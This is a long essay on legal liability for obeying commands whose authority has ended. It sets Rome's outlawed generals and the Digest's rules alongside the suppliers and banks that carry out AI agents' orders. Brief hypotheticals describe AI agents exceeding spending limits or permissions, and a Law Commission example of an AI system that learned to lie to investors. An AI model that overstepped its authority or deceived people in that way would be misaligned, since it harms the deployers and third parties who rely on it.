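# Liability for obeying someone whose authority has ended: Rome's outlawed generals and the people and firms that carry out AI agents' orders

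## The question and the ideas it needs

Soldiers act on a general's instructions, bank clerks on a customer's and couriers on a shipper's. Sometimes the person who gave the instruction had no right to give it, and the one who carried it out learns this only afterwards, or half suspected it and went ahead anyway. The law has long had to decide what should happen to the person who obeyed. Since 2025 the problem has come back with AI agents, which are AI systems that answer questions but also take actions to pursue a goal, such as buying, sending, running code or hiring. An AI agent can order stock, book a van or tell a bank to pay an invoice. When an agent goes beyond what its owner allowed, a person or firm may already have done what it asked.

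### The Roman rule in its popular form

The harshest answer comes from popular accounts of ancient Rome. A Roman governor held *imperium*, the legal power to command, above all to command an army. Inside Italy, only the elected magistrates, the consuls and praetors, could hold it. In January 49 BC Julius Caesar, who governed a territory running from southern Gaul to the eastern Adriatic, took a legion across the Rubicon, a small river on the border with Italy. In the usual telling, a general who led troops into Italy immediately lost his imperium. Commanding troops without it was a capital offence, as was obeying such a commander, and general and soldiers alike became outlaws under automatic sentence of death. *Caesar crossing the Rubicon*, on the popular history site Imperium Romanum, gives much the same account, including the death penalty for soldiers who went on obeying such a commander.

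The encyclopaedia version of this rule cites no ancient author, statute or modern historian. That is a problem because the rule combines several claims that need separate proof: that crossing the border ended a general's command without a vote or verdict, that commanding without imperium was punishable by death, that obeying such a commander was too, and that the soldiers needed no trial of their own. Someone could accept the claims about the general and reject those about his men. The claims can be tested against the record of the generals whom the Senate outlawed between 88 and 43 BC and what happened to their armies.

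Taken literally, the rule also applies regardless of what a soldier knew. A legionary who honestly believed Caesar's command was still valid would be as liable as one who knew it had ended. Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault or knowledge, and here the penalty is death.

### Four defects in an order

An order can lack authority for different reasons, which are easier to describe with the term "principal", meaning the person or body on whose behalf, and within whose limits, another acts. The general's principal was the Roman state. An AI agent's principal is usually its deployer, the person or firm that sets it to work and grants its permissions. The examples below use an AI agent that buys supplies for a company.

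| Defect | A general | An AI purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never had authority | A private citizen raises a legion and commands it. | Software that nobody at the company deployed orders laptops in its name. |
| Exceeded it | A governor takes his army to war outside his province. | An agent with a limit of $10,000 per order places one for $40,000. |
| Let it expire | A general's term ends and he goes on giving orders. | The company allowed purchases until 30 June, and the agent buys on 1 July. |
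| Had it revoked | The people vote to end his command and he marches anyway. | The company cancels the permission at noon, and an order goes out at 12:05. |

Lapsed authority was once real but has ended, for example through expiry, revocation, death, incapacity or forfeiture. Exceeded authority is different, because the authority still exists but does not cover the act.

Caesar's crossing could be described under more than one of the table's headings, because his term was close to its end, the Senate had ordered him to disband his army, and he had led it out of his province. Under the popular rule, overstepping a limit also ends the whole command. Modern agency law does not usually work like that. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a human agent who may spend up to $100 on sending a document and spends $150. If the extra spending falls outside the agent's authority,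 the agent owes the $50 difference, but nothing in the example cancels the authority to send the document. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, lists events that end an agent's authority, including death, loss of capacity, agreement, changed circumstances and revocation. Overstepping a limit is not on the list, though a principal who finds out may revoke the authority.

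For the person who receives the order, the important thing about a defect in authority is how easy it is to discover. A supplier can phone the company and learn that it has no purchasing agent. An expiry date may be printed on a document. A spending limit may exist only in the deployer's settings, and a revocation made five minutes ago is almost impossible to detect. The Restatement makes some allowance for this. A revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it, and a principal's death ends the authority as against an outsider only when the outsider has notice of the death. It is unclear what would count as notice to a piece of software.

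### Actual and apparent authority

Actual authority is what the principal really permitted, and it goes beyond the words of the instruction because nobody spells everything out. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe a boss who at 3 p.m. hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone without mentioning a price. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, though UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the most expensive option, given the urgency and the lack of direction.

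The same reasoning is harder to apply to software. One real shopping agent paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. Perhaps "buy eggs" carries an unspoken instruction to get a good price, but as Riedl and Desai point out, an agent shopping just after a bird flu outbreak would have to weigh a high price against going without a staple food. The Restatement's test of actual authority is what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted, and a court cannot easily apply that test to a program. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user's commands and permission settings might prove express authority, and that repeatedly letting the agent do the same sort of task without stepping in might prove implied authority.

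Apparent authority protects outsiders, who cannot see any of this. (English and Australian lawyers also call it ostensible authority.) It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, and the belief goes back to something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances do not count, however persuasive. Two cases that the agency scholar Deborah DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, sets side by side make the boundary fairly clear:

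- In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a seller of old railcars received an email from a man whose address carried Recovery Express's domain name. He took the railcars away, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The company had given him the email address, but an address alone gives nobody reason to think its holder can buy railcars. Otherwise, the court observed, the night watchman could sign the same contracts as the president.
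- In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company sent a man to hire singers for recitals. It had told him to promise payment only out of each recital's takings. He promised ordinary, unconditional fees, and the singers knew nothing of the restriction. The company had to honour his promises, because it had put him in a position where any singer would expect him to offer normal terms.

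A supplier who gets an order from an unknown AI agent with a company email address looks a lot like the railcar seller, while one whom the company has told "our agent handles purchasing now" is much closer to the singers. Cases in between are harder. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents carry digital credentials that record what they are allowed to do, but it leaves open whether showing one would itself create apparent authority, including when it misstates the agent's limits.

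Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under the Restatement, it ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. So a supplier who has filled an agent's orders for a year may still rely on the agent's apparent authority for a while after the company has secretly withdrawn permission. Caesar's soldiers might have wanted a similar rule, since they had followed him with the state's approval before that January. But the doctrine covers whether a principal is bound by a deal, and does not settle whether soldiers should be put to death for marching on their own capital.

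### Three things "liable" can mean

Suppose a company tells its AI agent to have a storage unit cleared. The agent instructs a contractor to empty the unit next door as well, and the contractor throws away a stranger's furniture worth $8,000. The question of whether the contractor is liable combines three separate questions.

One is whether to punish the contractor. In England and Wales, most criminal offences require a particular state of mind, such as knowledge or intent, as *AI and the Law* (2025) explains. A contractor who believed the instruction was valid will often lack it. The Law Commission, the official law reform adviser that published the paper, notes that this requirement can leave nobody guilty when AI is involved. In its example, a company's AI system has learned to lie to investors because lying brings in more agreements. No employee reads the messages before they go out,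 so prosecutors may struggle to prove that the company knew of the lies or was reckless about them.

Whether the contractor must compensate the furniture's owner is a separate question, because a negligence claim doesn't require a guilty mind. It requires a duty of care, a failure to meet that duty, and reasonably foreseeable harm caused by the failure. So a contractor whom no prosecutor would charge might still owe $8,000 for not checking the number on the door.

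Another question is who finally bears the $8,000 loss. The contractor might pay the owner and then recover the money from the company, which is called indemnity. Under the ordinary rule for human agents, as Desai and Riedl describe it, a principal must cover costs, including legal costs, that the agent incurs while acting within its authority. The rule does not cover acts outside that authority, which is where the dispute arises. Firms can write their own indemnities into contracts, and Frankfurt Kurnit expects firms that deploy AI agents to demand them from vendors, and vendors to try to push the risk back. Such terms bind only the firms that signed them, not consumers or regulators.

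The popular Roman rule is about punishment and nothing else. Executing a legionary repays nobody for a burnt farm.

### Where the AI agent stands

The word "agent" is misleading here. In law an agent serves someone else, as an AI agent loosely serves its deployer. But when an AI agent tells a courier to collect a parcel, or a bank to send money, it is giving the orders. Its position is like that of the Roman general, who served the state and commanded legionaries, and the courier's is like that of a legionary. A harmless early example is AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional player of the board game Go in 2015. It chose the moves but, as the Law Commission mentions, needed a human to put the pieces on the board.

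The comparison is limited because a soldier owed obedience and risked punishment for refusing, while a courier or contractor is bound by at most a contract and can usually refuse the job or call someone to check.

The bigger difference is that an AI agent, unlike a Roman general, has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. DeMott, writing in 2006, compared a computer program that makes deals to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. She treated it as its user's tool, so an unforeseen malfunction has the same consequences for the user under agency law as the malfunction of any other tool. On a strict reading, it would make no sense to say that an AI agent exceeded its authority, because a tool has no authority. The phrase is still useful for describing a gap between what the deployer permitted and what the software did, however a court treats that gap. The gap is also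 wider than it was in 2006, when such programs worked within constraints that somebody had coded. An agent built on a large language model has, as Desai and Riedl put it, no obvious limit on the range of actions it can take.

Courts and legal bodies have so far refused to treat AI as a legal person. Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own wrong answers. According to Blycha and colleagues, the tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, also took the view in 2026 that AI is not a legal person. *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises the Taskforce's further conclusion that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI. Vicarious liability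 makes an employer, for example, answerable for a wrong that an employee committed, but the wrongdoer must be a legal person. The victim therefore has to find a wrong by some human or firm, such as an employee's careless use of the AI, or a duty that its holder cannot hand over to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely.

Punishing the software would achieve little. The threat of prison or ruin restrains human agents because they want to avoid it, but Desai and Riedl observe that software is not aware of penalties in this way. The Law Commission raises the possibility, which it calls perhaps radical, of giving some AI systems legal personality. This could fill gaps where nobody is currently liable, and could even give the systems themselves a reason to behave. But developers might use the AI to shield themselves from liability, and someone would have to work out how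 an AI could hold enough money to be worth suing. For now, if the Roman rule were applied to an AI agent, only the humans and firms around it could be condemned.

The parties involved with an AI agent differ in how much they control it and know about it. The deployer chose to use the agent, set its limits and can switch it off. The downstream operator is the person or firm that carries out the agent's instruction, such as a courier, contractor or bank. It may know nothing about the agent's limits, and the case for holding it liable is weakest when it had no reason to doubt the instruction. A model developer, a software vendor and others may also have supplied parts of the system.

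One firm can be both deployer and downstream operator. A bank whose AI agent tells its payments department to send money is both within a single transaction. The Law Commission imagines a traveller's AI agent negotiating the price of a room with a hotel's AI agent. The hotel is the deployer of the agent that agreed the price, and a downstream operator when it honours the booking. If neither side authorised the price, it will matter a good deal whether the hotel is answering as deployer or as downstream operator.

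Firms that receive AI agents' orders can refuse them more easily than a legionary at the Rubicon could refuse Caesar's, and some are doing so without waiting for the law. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts. Jeff McMillan, a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, explained that there are no agreed standards for how a bank verifies an agent, what the customer authorised it to do, or "who is liable when it goes wrong".

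## Roman generals declared enemies, and what happened to their soldiers, 88 to 43 BC

### How a general got a command and lost it

Imperium came from a public decision. Each year the Roman people elected consuls and praetors, who held it while in office. Afterward, the state could keep one of these men on to govern a province and command the troops there, as it had done with Caesar in Gaul. The Senate could also confer a command on someone who had never held office. In January 43 BC the orator and former consul Cicero asked it to do this for Octavian, Caesar's 19-year-old heir and the future emperor Augustus. Octavian had by then held an army together for about two months without a command. In *Philippic 5*, one of his speeches against Mark Antony, Cicero argued that nobody could run a war or hold an army together without one.

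A general's command ended when his term ran out and a successor took over, or when the people voted to take it away. In 105 BC the governor Caepio refused to combine his army with a consul's against the Cimbri, a migrating northern people, and Rome suffered its worst defeat since Hannibal's victory at Cannae in 216. Caepio escaped, and even a defeat on that scale did not by itself end his command. *A Study of the Crimen Maiestatis Imminutae* (Bauman, 1963) recounts that he lost his imperium, the legal power to command, by formal abrogation on his return. The next year a tribune, one of the officials elected to protect ordinary citizens, carried a law that expelled from the Senate anyone who had lost a command in this way.

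A general's command could end when he crossed the sacred boundary around the city of Rome. According to a translator's note in *Philippic 5*, a commander with an army could enter the city only if he gave up his imperium, except on the day of a triumph, or victory parade. Politicians kept to this rule even in the crisis of January 49 BC. Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, written more than two centuries later, describes the senators walking out past the boundary to meet Pompey, Caesar's rival, and giving him money and troops. Pompey governed Spain through deputies and was neither consul nor praetor that year. He still held a command in Italy, so the common statement that only consuls and praetors could do so is too strong.

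In January 43, six years after Caesar crossed the Rubicon, Antony was besieging a rival governor at Mutina (modern Modena), north of the river, and the Senate ordered him to stop. According to a translator's note in Perseids' *Civil Wars*, an online edition of the Greek historian Appian, Antony was to come back across the Rubicon, but not within 200 miles of Rome. The distance limit is hard to explain unless the senators expected him to bring soldiers, although in Dio's version he had to give up his legions. If he was to bring soldiers, the Senate was ordering a general to do what supposedly made every man in his army an outlaw. Whether the crossing was lawful would then have depended on whether he had permission.

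### What the treason laws forbade

Taking an army out of one's province without permission was a crime. In 55 BC Aulus Gabinius, the governor of Syria, marched to Egypt and restored its deposed king in return for a large sum of money. Cicero attacked him that year in the speech *Against Piso*, translated on the website Attalus. He said that Gabinius had left his province, led his army out of it, made war on his own initiative and entered a king's realm without orders from the people or the Senate. Many old statutes forbade all this, he said, above all the Cornelian law on treason and the Julian law on misconduct by governors. Lucius Cornelius Sulla passed the Cornelian law a few years after he had himself marched on Rome. Caesar passed the Julian law in 59 BC and later broke it by crossing the Rubicon with his army.

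Cicero hated Gabinius, who had been consul when Cicero went into exile, and the speech is mostly abuse. But he would have gained little by inventing statutes, because he was speaking to senators who had governed provinces themselves. Every item on his list is something a governor does, and he had no charge to bring against the legionaries who had marched to Alexandria behind Gabinius.

Treason in Rome was a very broad offence. Bauman's examples include losing a battle, leaving a province without authority, interrupting a tribune, and holding court while drunk or in women's clothes. Only an official could commit most of these, and Bauman discusses a view that nobody below the rank of magistrate or senator could be guilty of treason. On that view, an ordinary soldier could not commit treason by following his general, though he could break other laws.

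The offence also required a trial. The tribune Norbanus led a violent disturbance at Caepio's trial, probably in 103 BC. He was not tried for treason until about nine years later, on Bauman's dating, and the jury acquitted him. Caesar's enemies likewise wanted to prosecute him for his conduct as consul and as governor of Gaul, and Bauman treats Caesar's determination to avoid a trial as one factor in the outbreak of the civil war.

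### How the Senate turned a citizen into an enemy

The hostis declaration was faster and much more dangerous. *Hostis* is the Latin for an enemy of the state, and the declaration put a Roman citizen in the same position as a foreign enemy. The historian Annie Allély published a book on the procedure in 2013, and her publisher, Ausonius Éditions, gives 88 to 40 BC as the period of its use. From Julien Delhez's review of it in *Comptes rendus* (2015) and the ancient accounts, it worked roughly like this:

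1. The Senate voted on one or more named people whom those in power regarded as a danger. In 88 BC the popular assembly passed a law to the same effect.
2. The people named lost two old protections. They could no longer appeal to the people against a magistrate's punishment, and a tribune could no longer save them with his veto.
3. The state took their property. It also cut off whatever men and supplies they had been getting from Rome.
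4. Anyone who met them could kill them without fear of prosecution, or bring them to the consuls.

Being declared an enemy amounted in practice to losing citizenship. Cicero certainly treated citizen and enemy as opposites when he asked the Senate how Hannibal could be an enemy and Antony a citizen. The decree allowed anyone to kill the person named. Unlike a death sentence, it followed no trial and gave no official a duty to carry out an execution on a particular day, so the killing depended on someone being willing to do it.

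The Senate declared enemies by name, so a legionary in a declared enemy's army was not himself a declared enemy unless it had added words that covered him.

### 88 BC: Sulla's six legions

In 88 BC Sulla was consul and had six legions near Nola in southern Italy, ready to sail against Mithridates, king of Pontus on the Black Sea. The consuls had suspended public business in Rome, but the tribune Sulpicius held a vote anyway and used armed gangs to push through a law. It transferred command of the war from Sulla, who remained consul, to Gaius Marius, an old general who held no office at the time.

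In *Civil Wars*, Appian writes that Sulla's soldiers expected a profitable campaign and were afraid that Marius would take other troops instead. Sulla called them together, complained of how his enemies had treated him, and asked them to be ready to obey orders, but did not dare to say which. The soldiers themselves told him to lead them to Rome. All his senior officers except one quaestor, a junior magistrate, then left him because they would not lead an army against their own country.

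The officers and the men had much the same facts but came to opposite conclusions. Ancient and modern writers usually say the soldiers wanted plunder. Pollock (2014), in *The Emergence of the Roman Politically Interventionist Legion in 88 BC*, thinks this is true but insufficient, since Roman soldiers had always hoped to profit from war but had never before marched on Rome. He also points to other causes, such as the recent war against Rome's Italian allies, which had accustomed the legions to fighting people much like themselves. Another factor, in the background, was confusion about who legitimately represented the state, which Sulla was able to exploit. Soldiers had reason to be confused, because the other consul, Quintus Pompeius, came out and joined the army, so anyone who wanted to check whether the march was lawful would have found both of the year's consuls leading it.

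Sulla's army fought its way into Rome. Sulla then publicly punished some of his soldiers for robbing people along the road, and Appian mentions no other punishment in the ranks. The consuls annulled Sulpicius's laws as illegal, and if those laws had never been valid, Sulla had never lost his command. About twelve people who had defended Rome, among them Sulpicius, Marius and Marius's son, were declared enemies of the state, partly because they had "borne arms against the consuls". Sulla's soldiers went to Capua and then to the war they had wanted.

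The decree worked badly even against the twelve. Pursuers caught and killed Sulpicius, but Marius fled to the small town of Minturnae. The magistrates there knew about the proclamation but did not want to kill a man who had been consul six times themselves, so they sent a Gaul to do it with a sword. In Appian's account, the Gaul lost his nerve and ran out of the room, and the magistrates then let Marius leave. Appian does not report any penalty for the magistrates or for the officers who had refused to follow Sulla.

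A year later, while Sulla was in the East with a large army and plenty of money, his opponents held Rome and declared him an enemy in turn. According to Delhez's summary of Allély, the declaration failed and backfired on the people behind it by giving Sulla a reason to come back and destroy them. When he returned, the consul Scipio's entire army went over to him. Appian describes the consul and his son left alone in their tent. The soldiers had deserted a serving consul for a man whom the government in Rome had outlawed, and they ended up on the winning side.

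### 63 BC: a deadline that nobody took

Unlike Sulla, Lucius Sergius Catilina, known in English as Catiline, had never been consul. He had lost the elections for that office and was planning to seize power instead. Late in 63 BC he left Rome to join his ally Manlius, who was gathering an armed force in Etruria, north of the city. He took with him the fasces, the bundles of rods that attendants carried in front of a magistrate, though he had no right to them. A governor's men might honestly believe that his command was still running, but Catiline had no command, which makes this the clearest defect in authority of all the episodes.

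The Senate's treatment of Catiline's followers indicates that Roman law did not automatically condemn those who obeyed a man without imperium. Sallust, who was a young man at the time, reports in *Catiline's War* that the Senate declared Catiline and Manlius enemies by name. The rest could go unpunished if they laid down their arms before a fixed day, except for men already under sentence for capital crimes. That exception suggests that the senators considered separately who deserved to die, and did not think being in the camp was enough.

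Sallust writes that not one man deserted in response to the offer, and he blames a kind of sickness that had infected people's minds. Early in 62 an army sent by the Senate destroyed Catiline's force. Nearly all his men died fighting, so nobody had to decide what to do with a large number of followers who surrendered after the deadline.

As consul, Cicero had conspirators executed in Rome, including the praetor Lentulus. Lentulus was an organiser of the plot, not a soldier obeying orders. Allély still counts his execution among the abuses connected with the hostis declaration, because he was a serving magistrate and had no trial.

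### 49 BC: Caesar's ultimatum

The Senate's terms for ending Caesar's command in January 49 did not depend on his crossing the Rubicon, although this is the case the popular rule ought to fit best. Several ancient writers, including Caesar himself, report what the Senate voted. In Caesar's *Civil War*, the motion was that he should disband his army before a certain day, and that the Senate should declare him an enemy if he disobeyed. Dio's version is nearly the same, but adds that Caesar had to hand over his office to his successors. Caesar was to lose his command through expiry and a vote, and he had a deadline.

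Neither version mentions Caesar's legionaries. Caesar is a partisan witness who wrote to justify himself, so if the Senate had threatened his soldiers with death, he would have had every reason to say so. The threat would have helped him show that his opponents were the aggressors, and it would also have been useful to tell the soldiers about it.

According to Dio, Caesar went to Ariminum (now Rimini), leaving his province with troops for the first time. He assembled the soldiers there and had Curio, a political ally who had just come from Rome, describe what the Senate had done. Then Caesar spoke himself. The soldiers therefore heard that the Senate had turned against their general from people who wanted them to keep marching.

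Titus Labienus, who had been Caesar's chief lieutenant in Gaul, was the one senior officer who left him. According to Dio, Labienus had become rich and famous and had started to behave as Caesar's equal, Caesar had cooled towards him, and he left because he feared harm. Dio could not have known his motives for certain, and Labienus may also have been unwilling to follow an unlawful order. He lost little by leaving, since Caesar sent his money and baggage after him, according to Plutarch in a biography on Perseids.

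Pompey, on the other side, made the broadest threat of that month. Dio reports that when Pompey abandoned Rome, he announced that he would regard anyone who stayed behind in the same light as those working against him. This covered even people who had obeyed nobody and simply stayed home. Caesar instead absorbed Pompey's troops into his own army. Ordinary soldiers on the losing side were usually just given a new commander. Caesar's own veterans received land in new colonies, where Octavian went to recruit them five years later.

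### 43 BC: three deadlines in six months

After Caesar's murder in March 44, his former supporters split. Antony held authority as consul, while Octavian had none and raised an army on his own initiative that autumn. Two of Antony's legions, the Martian and the Fourth, then went over to Octavian.

The soldiers in those legions had all broken the popular rule by deserting a commander who had imperium to obey one who had none, and the Senate thanked them for it. In January Cicero proposed giving the two legions land, a discharge at the end of the war, and the money that Octavian had promised them. Appian confirms that the Senate voted the money from public funds, along with a gilded statue of Octavian. Cicero also proposed that the officer who had brought over the Fourth Legion be allowed to stand for office three years early.

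Cicero openly acknowledged the legal difficulty. The legions deserved praise if they had left an enemy of the state but blame if they had deserted their consul, and the Senate had not declared Antony an enemy. Cicero argued that it must have done so in substance when it praised the soldiers in December. As law, this is backwards, because a legionary deciding what to do in November needed to know Antony's status then, and that status depended on a vote the Senate was still refusing to hold in January.

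Cicero proposed that any of Antony's men who left him before 1 February should suffer no penalty for having served him. The proposal was part of a motion for immediate war, which Cicero was defending against a rival motion to send envoys first, according to the Perseids introduction to the speech. The Senate sent the envoys. But Dio writes that the Senate also ordered Antony's followers to go home before a given day or be treated as enemies, so some version of Cicero's proposal seems to have passed, perhaps with a different date.

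The envoys came back with a list of demands. Antony wanted land and rewards for his six legions, and he wanted his followers to be safe from prosecution for any illegal acts they had committed. In other words, he was bargaining over the liability of the people who had carried out his orders. Cicero thought it outrageous that men who ought to be begging for pardon were asking for farms. But on 3 February he proposed a pardon himself, and the text survives in the eighth *Philippic*, which is also on Attalus. The terms were as follows:

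- Antony's men had until 15 March to lay down their arms and join one of the commanders on the Senate's side. If they did, nobody would hold their service under Antony against them.
- If any of them had done something that deserved a reward, the consuls would put it to the Senate at the first opportunity.
- Anyone who set out to join Antony after the decree would, in the Senate's view, be acting against the interests of the state. The single exception was Lucius Varius, Antony's envoy, who had to carry the answer back.

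The draft sets no penalty. It uses an old formula of censure, "acting against the interests of the state", which warned people that they might face unspecified consequences later. Bauman quotes a decree that used the formula some sixty years earlier about a tribune who was proposing cheap grain. The draft also treats people who were already in Antony's army more leniently than people who joined after public notice of the dispute. That distinction makes sense only if people thought it mattered what a soldier could have known.

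The last deadline was the most severe. Marcus Lepidus, who governed southern Gaul and part of Spain, went over to Antony on 29 May. His lieutenant Juventius tried to talk him out of it and, when he failed, killed himself in front of the troops. Dio's *Roman History* (46.51) records that the Senate voted Juventius a statue and a public funeral. A letter in Cicero's *Letters to his Friends* reports that on 30 June the Senate unanimously declared Lepidus an enemy, together with everyone who had deserted the state with him, and that the followers had until 1 September to come to their senses.

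This is the first of these decrees to declare an army enemies as a group. Those of 88 and 63 had named individuals, and the ultimatum of 49 had threatened Caesar alone. It still gave the soldiers two months, whereas Cicero's proposals had given them one month in January and forty days in February. The Senate also had little power to enforce the decree. Cicero admitted in the same letter that the Senate's firmness depended chiefly on help from Cassius, one of Caesar's assassins, whose army was in Syria. In August Octavian marched on Rome with his own legions and made himself consul. By November he was ruling with Antony and Lepidus, and the men who had ignored the deadline of 1 September were serving the government. Soldiers of the three rulers killed Cicero in December.

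### The oath, and the danger of refusing

A Roman soldier swore an oath of obedience, the *sacramentum*, which created what Holbrook (2003), in *Loyalty and the Sacramentum in the Roman Republican Army*, calls a quasi-religious duty to the commander. Few ancient texts mention the oath explicitly, and most of those date from the time of the emperors, so it is not certain what a legionary swore in 49 BC. During the civil wars some generals also had their men swear personal oaths, which must have differed from the official wording. A man who had sworn loyalty to Caesar by name would not easily conclude that a vote in Rome had released him.

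Soldiers also faced a more immediate danger if they refused orders than if they obeyed. When Antony met his legions at Brundisium, on the heel of Italy, in the autumn of 44 BC, they shouted down his offer of money. According to Cicero, Antony then summoned centurions whose loyalty he doubted, officers who each led about eighty men, to the house where he was staying and had them killed in front of himself and his wife. Cicero was Antony's worst enemy and told the story to make him look as bad as possible. Still, a commander in the field could have a disobedient soldier killed the same afternoon, while the Senate was days away and gave Antony's soldiers until the middle of March to leave him.

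Senior officers had more choice than legionaries. Sulla's officers could ride to Rome, where they had houses and friends, and Labienus could cross to Pompey and still receive his luggage. A legionary who slipped away alone lost his pay, his share of any plunder and the land he hoped for, and he risked execution as a deserter if his general caught him. He was much safer leaving in a large group, as the Martian and Fourth legions did, and Scipio's army before them.

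The periods of grace look sensible because the Senate could not realistically expect a man to leave the ranks on the day his general's command ended. It could give him a deadline, a place to go and a promise that he would be safe there. The purpose was to take the army away from the general, which would have been easier than fighting it. An automatic death sentence would have kept the soldiers with him, because men who are already condemned have no reason to surrender.

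### How many soldiers were punished?

Ancient writers record no legionary tried or executed in these four episodes for obeying a general whose command had ended. Sulla punished looters, Catiline's men died in battle, and Caesar's and Antony's men ended up on the winning side.

This silence is limited evidence, because ancient historians wrote about generals and seldom recorded what happened to ordinary soldiers. A few executions could easily have gone unrecorded. But Sulla had six legions in 88, and Holbrook puts a legion's paper strength at 4,800 men, though most were smaller, so his army had something under 29,000 men. If all of them had been under sentence of death, someone would have had to pardon or execute them, and Appian would probably have mentioned it.

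After his victory outside the walls of Rome in 82 BC, Sulla had several thousand prisoners killed, most of them Samnites from southern Italy. They had fought on the same side as that year's consuls, so this was a victor's massacre, not a punishment for obeying a man without imperium.

The popular rule is therefore wrong about the soldiers, who were not automatically condemned for following a general who had lost his command. The claim about the general has more support, since leading an army out of a province was a crime and anyone could kill a declared enemy. But punishing the crime required a prosecution, and declaring someone an enemy required a decree. Neither followed automatically from crossing a river, and Octavian was even honored with a statue after commanding an army without any authority.

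In practice, the declaration was a public political decree that named the leaders and, from 63 BC onwards, usually gave their followers a date by which they could leave without punishment. Whoever controlled the Senate at the time decided whom to name. Allély found that politicians used the procedure opportunistically, as Octavian did against his associate Salvidienus Rufus, who had not yet betrayed him. The decrees are therefore poor evidence of any settled Roman principle about obedience, and the jurists who later wrote about orders were dealing with cases from calmer circumstances.

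We can only guess how the popular version arose. It may combine the rule that entering the city ended a general's command with the treason law about leaving a province. Someone then seems to have added the threat of death from the enemy decrees and applied it to ordinary soldiers, leaving out the deadlines.

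## Roman jurists on orders given without the right to command

Roman jurists were legal experts who advised magistrates and litigants, and they wrote a great deal about who should pay for damaged property. One of their rules covers a free man who damages someone's property because another person told him to. This rule has more in common with the popular story about Caesar's soldiers than anything the Senate decreed does.

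Most of the jurists' writing survives only in the Digest, a collection of extracts from the sixth century AD. (A reference such as 9.2.37 gives the book, the title and the extract.) In the prefaces to *The Digest or Pandects*, the emperor Justinian describes the old law as filling two thousand volumes and more than three million lines, and orders his compilers to condense it into fifty books. He also tells them to correct any bad wording so that the correction looks like the author's original text. For many extracts, scholars have therefore had to ask how much the named jurist wrote.

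### The action for damage

The rule belongs to the law of damage to property. The main statute was the lex Aquilia, which Jurewicz (2021), in *Servus non in omnibus rebus sine poena domino dicto audiens esse solet*, dates to the third century BC. Judging by the extracts that Scott (1932) translates in *The Digest or Pandects*, a claim worked roughly like this:

- The owner of the damaged thing sued the person who had damaged it. For killing a slave or a herd animal, the defendant paid its highest value in the past year. For burning, breaking or spoiling anything else, he paid its value in the last thirty days.
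- A defendant who denied the claim and lost paid double.
- Carelessness was enough. A farmer who burned stubble on a windy day and set fire to a neighbour's vines was liable. One who had taken every precaution and met a sudden gust was not.
- The statute itself covered only direct damage. A midwife who gave a woman a fatal drug with her own hands came under it. If she passed the drug to the woman, who then took it herself, the claim needed a different action, which a magistrate granted on the particular facts.

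The Digest lists removing a useful wall as an example of Aquilian damage. But someone who merely tells another person to pull the wall down has not physically touched it, so on a strict view only the person who pulled it down did the damage.

### Who answers for the order

Javolenus, who wrote around AD 100, says that if a free man does damage with his own hands on another's order, the owner of the damaged property can sue the person who gave the order, "provided he had the right of commanding" (9.2.37, trans. Scott). If that person had no such right, the owner must sue the man who did the damage. The Latin for "right of commanding" is *ius imperandi*, from the same verb as *imperium*.

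The subordinate's liability therefore depends on whether the person who gave the order had the right to command. Suppose two men each smash a gate on orders. The first obeys a real magistrate without thinking, and the owner sues the magistrate. The second asks every sensible question before obeying an impostor who has attendants and a convincing document, yet the owner sues the man who smashed the gate. The popular rule about Caesar's army works in the same way, except that the subordinate in Javolenus's text owes damages, while the legionary supposedly faced execution.

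Javolenus does not explain who has the right of commanding. He is writing about free men, so he can't mean a master's power over slaves. The most likely candidates are magistrates, army officers and fathers with legal power over their grown sons. Employers are less likely, because a hired man owes work under a contract and can leave.

Refusing an order could also get a subordinate into trouble. In another extract, Javolenus says that nobody who refuses to obey a magistrate is free from fraud (50.17.199, translated by Scott in *The Civil Law*). Yet the jurist Paul holds that a magistrate's act is void if it has nothing to do with his judicial duties (50.17.170). An attendant given a dubious order had to decide where those duties ended, and could be in the wrong either way.

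It is less clear that Javolenus's rule amounts to strict liability. He says whom to sue, but not that the suit must succeed. The owner presumably still had to show fault, so a man who had taken care and made a reasonable mistake about the order might have escaped liability.

That defence is compatible with two other extracts that seem to exclude it. Someone who kills a slave, believing him to be a free man, is liable (9.2.45.2), but this killer has no innocent belief to plead, because killing a free man would also have been wrong. A town magistrate who seizes property, wrongly thinking that the law allows it, and returns it ruined is also liable (9.2.29.7). But the jurist Ulpian adds that the same can be said when the seizure was lawful, so the magistrate seems to be liable for the damage to the goods and not for his mistake.

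A lot then depends on how much care the statute demanded. Ulpian writes that even the slightest fault counts (9.2.44), and most scholars take this as a general rule. On that view, a man who could have asked one more question before obeying would nearly always be liable. Tellegen-Couperus (2008), in *The limits of culpa levissima*, argues that Ulpian meant something much narrower, connecting his sentence to the next one, about a master who knowingly lets his slave hurt someone. She says a general rule would have made daily life in Rome impossible, and the jurists would not have bothered to explain fault so often.

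The jurists' arguments support her. In one of their cases (9.2.11), a ball hits a barber's hand while he is shaving a slave, and the razor cuts the slave's throat. One jurist blames the ball player. Another blames the barber, who perhaps should not have worked next to a ball game. A third suggestion is that anyone who gets shaved in such a place has only himself to blame. If any slip were enough to make someone liable, the jurists would have had less to argue about.

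### Orders too serious to obey

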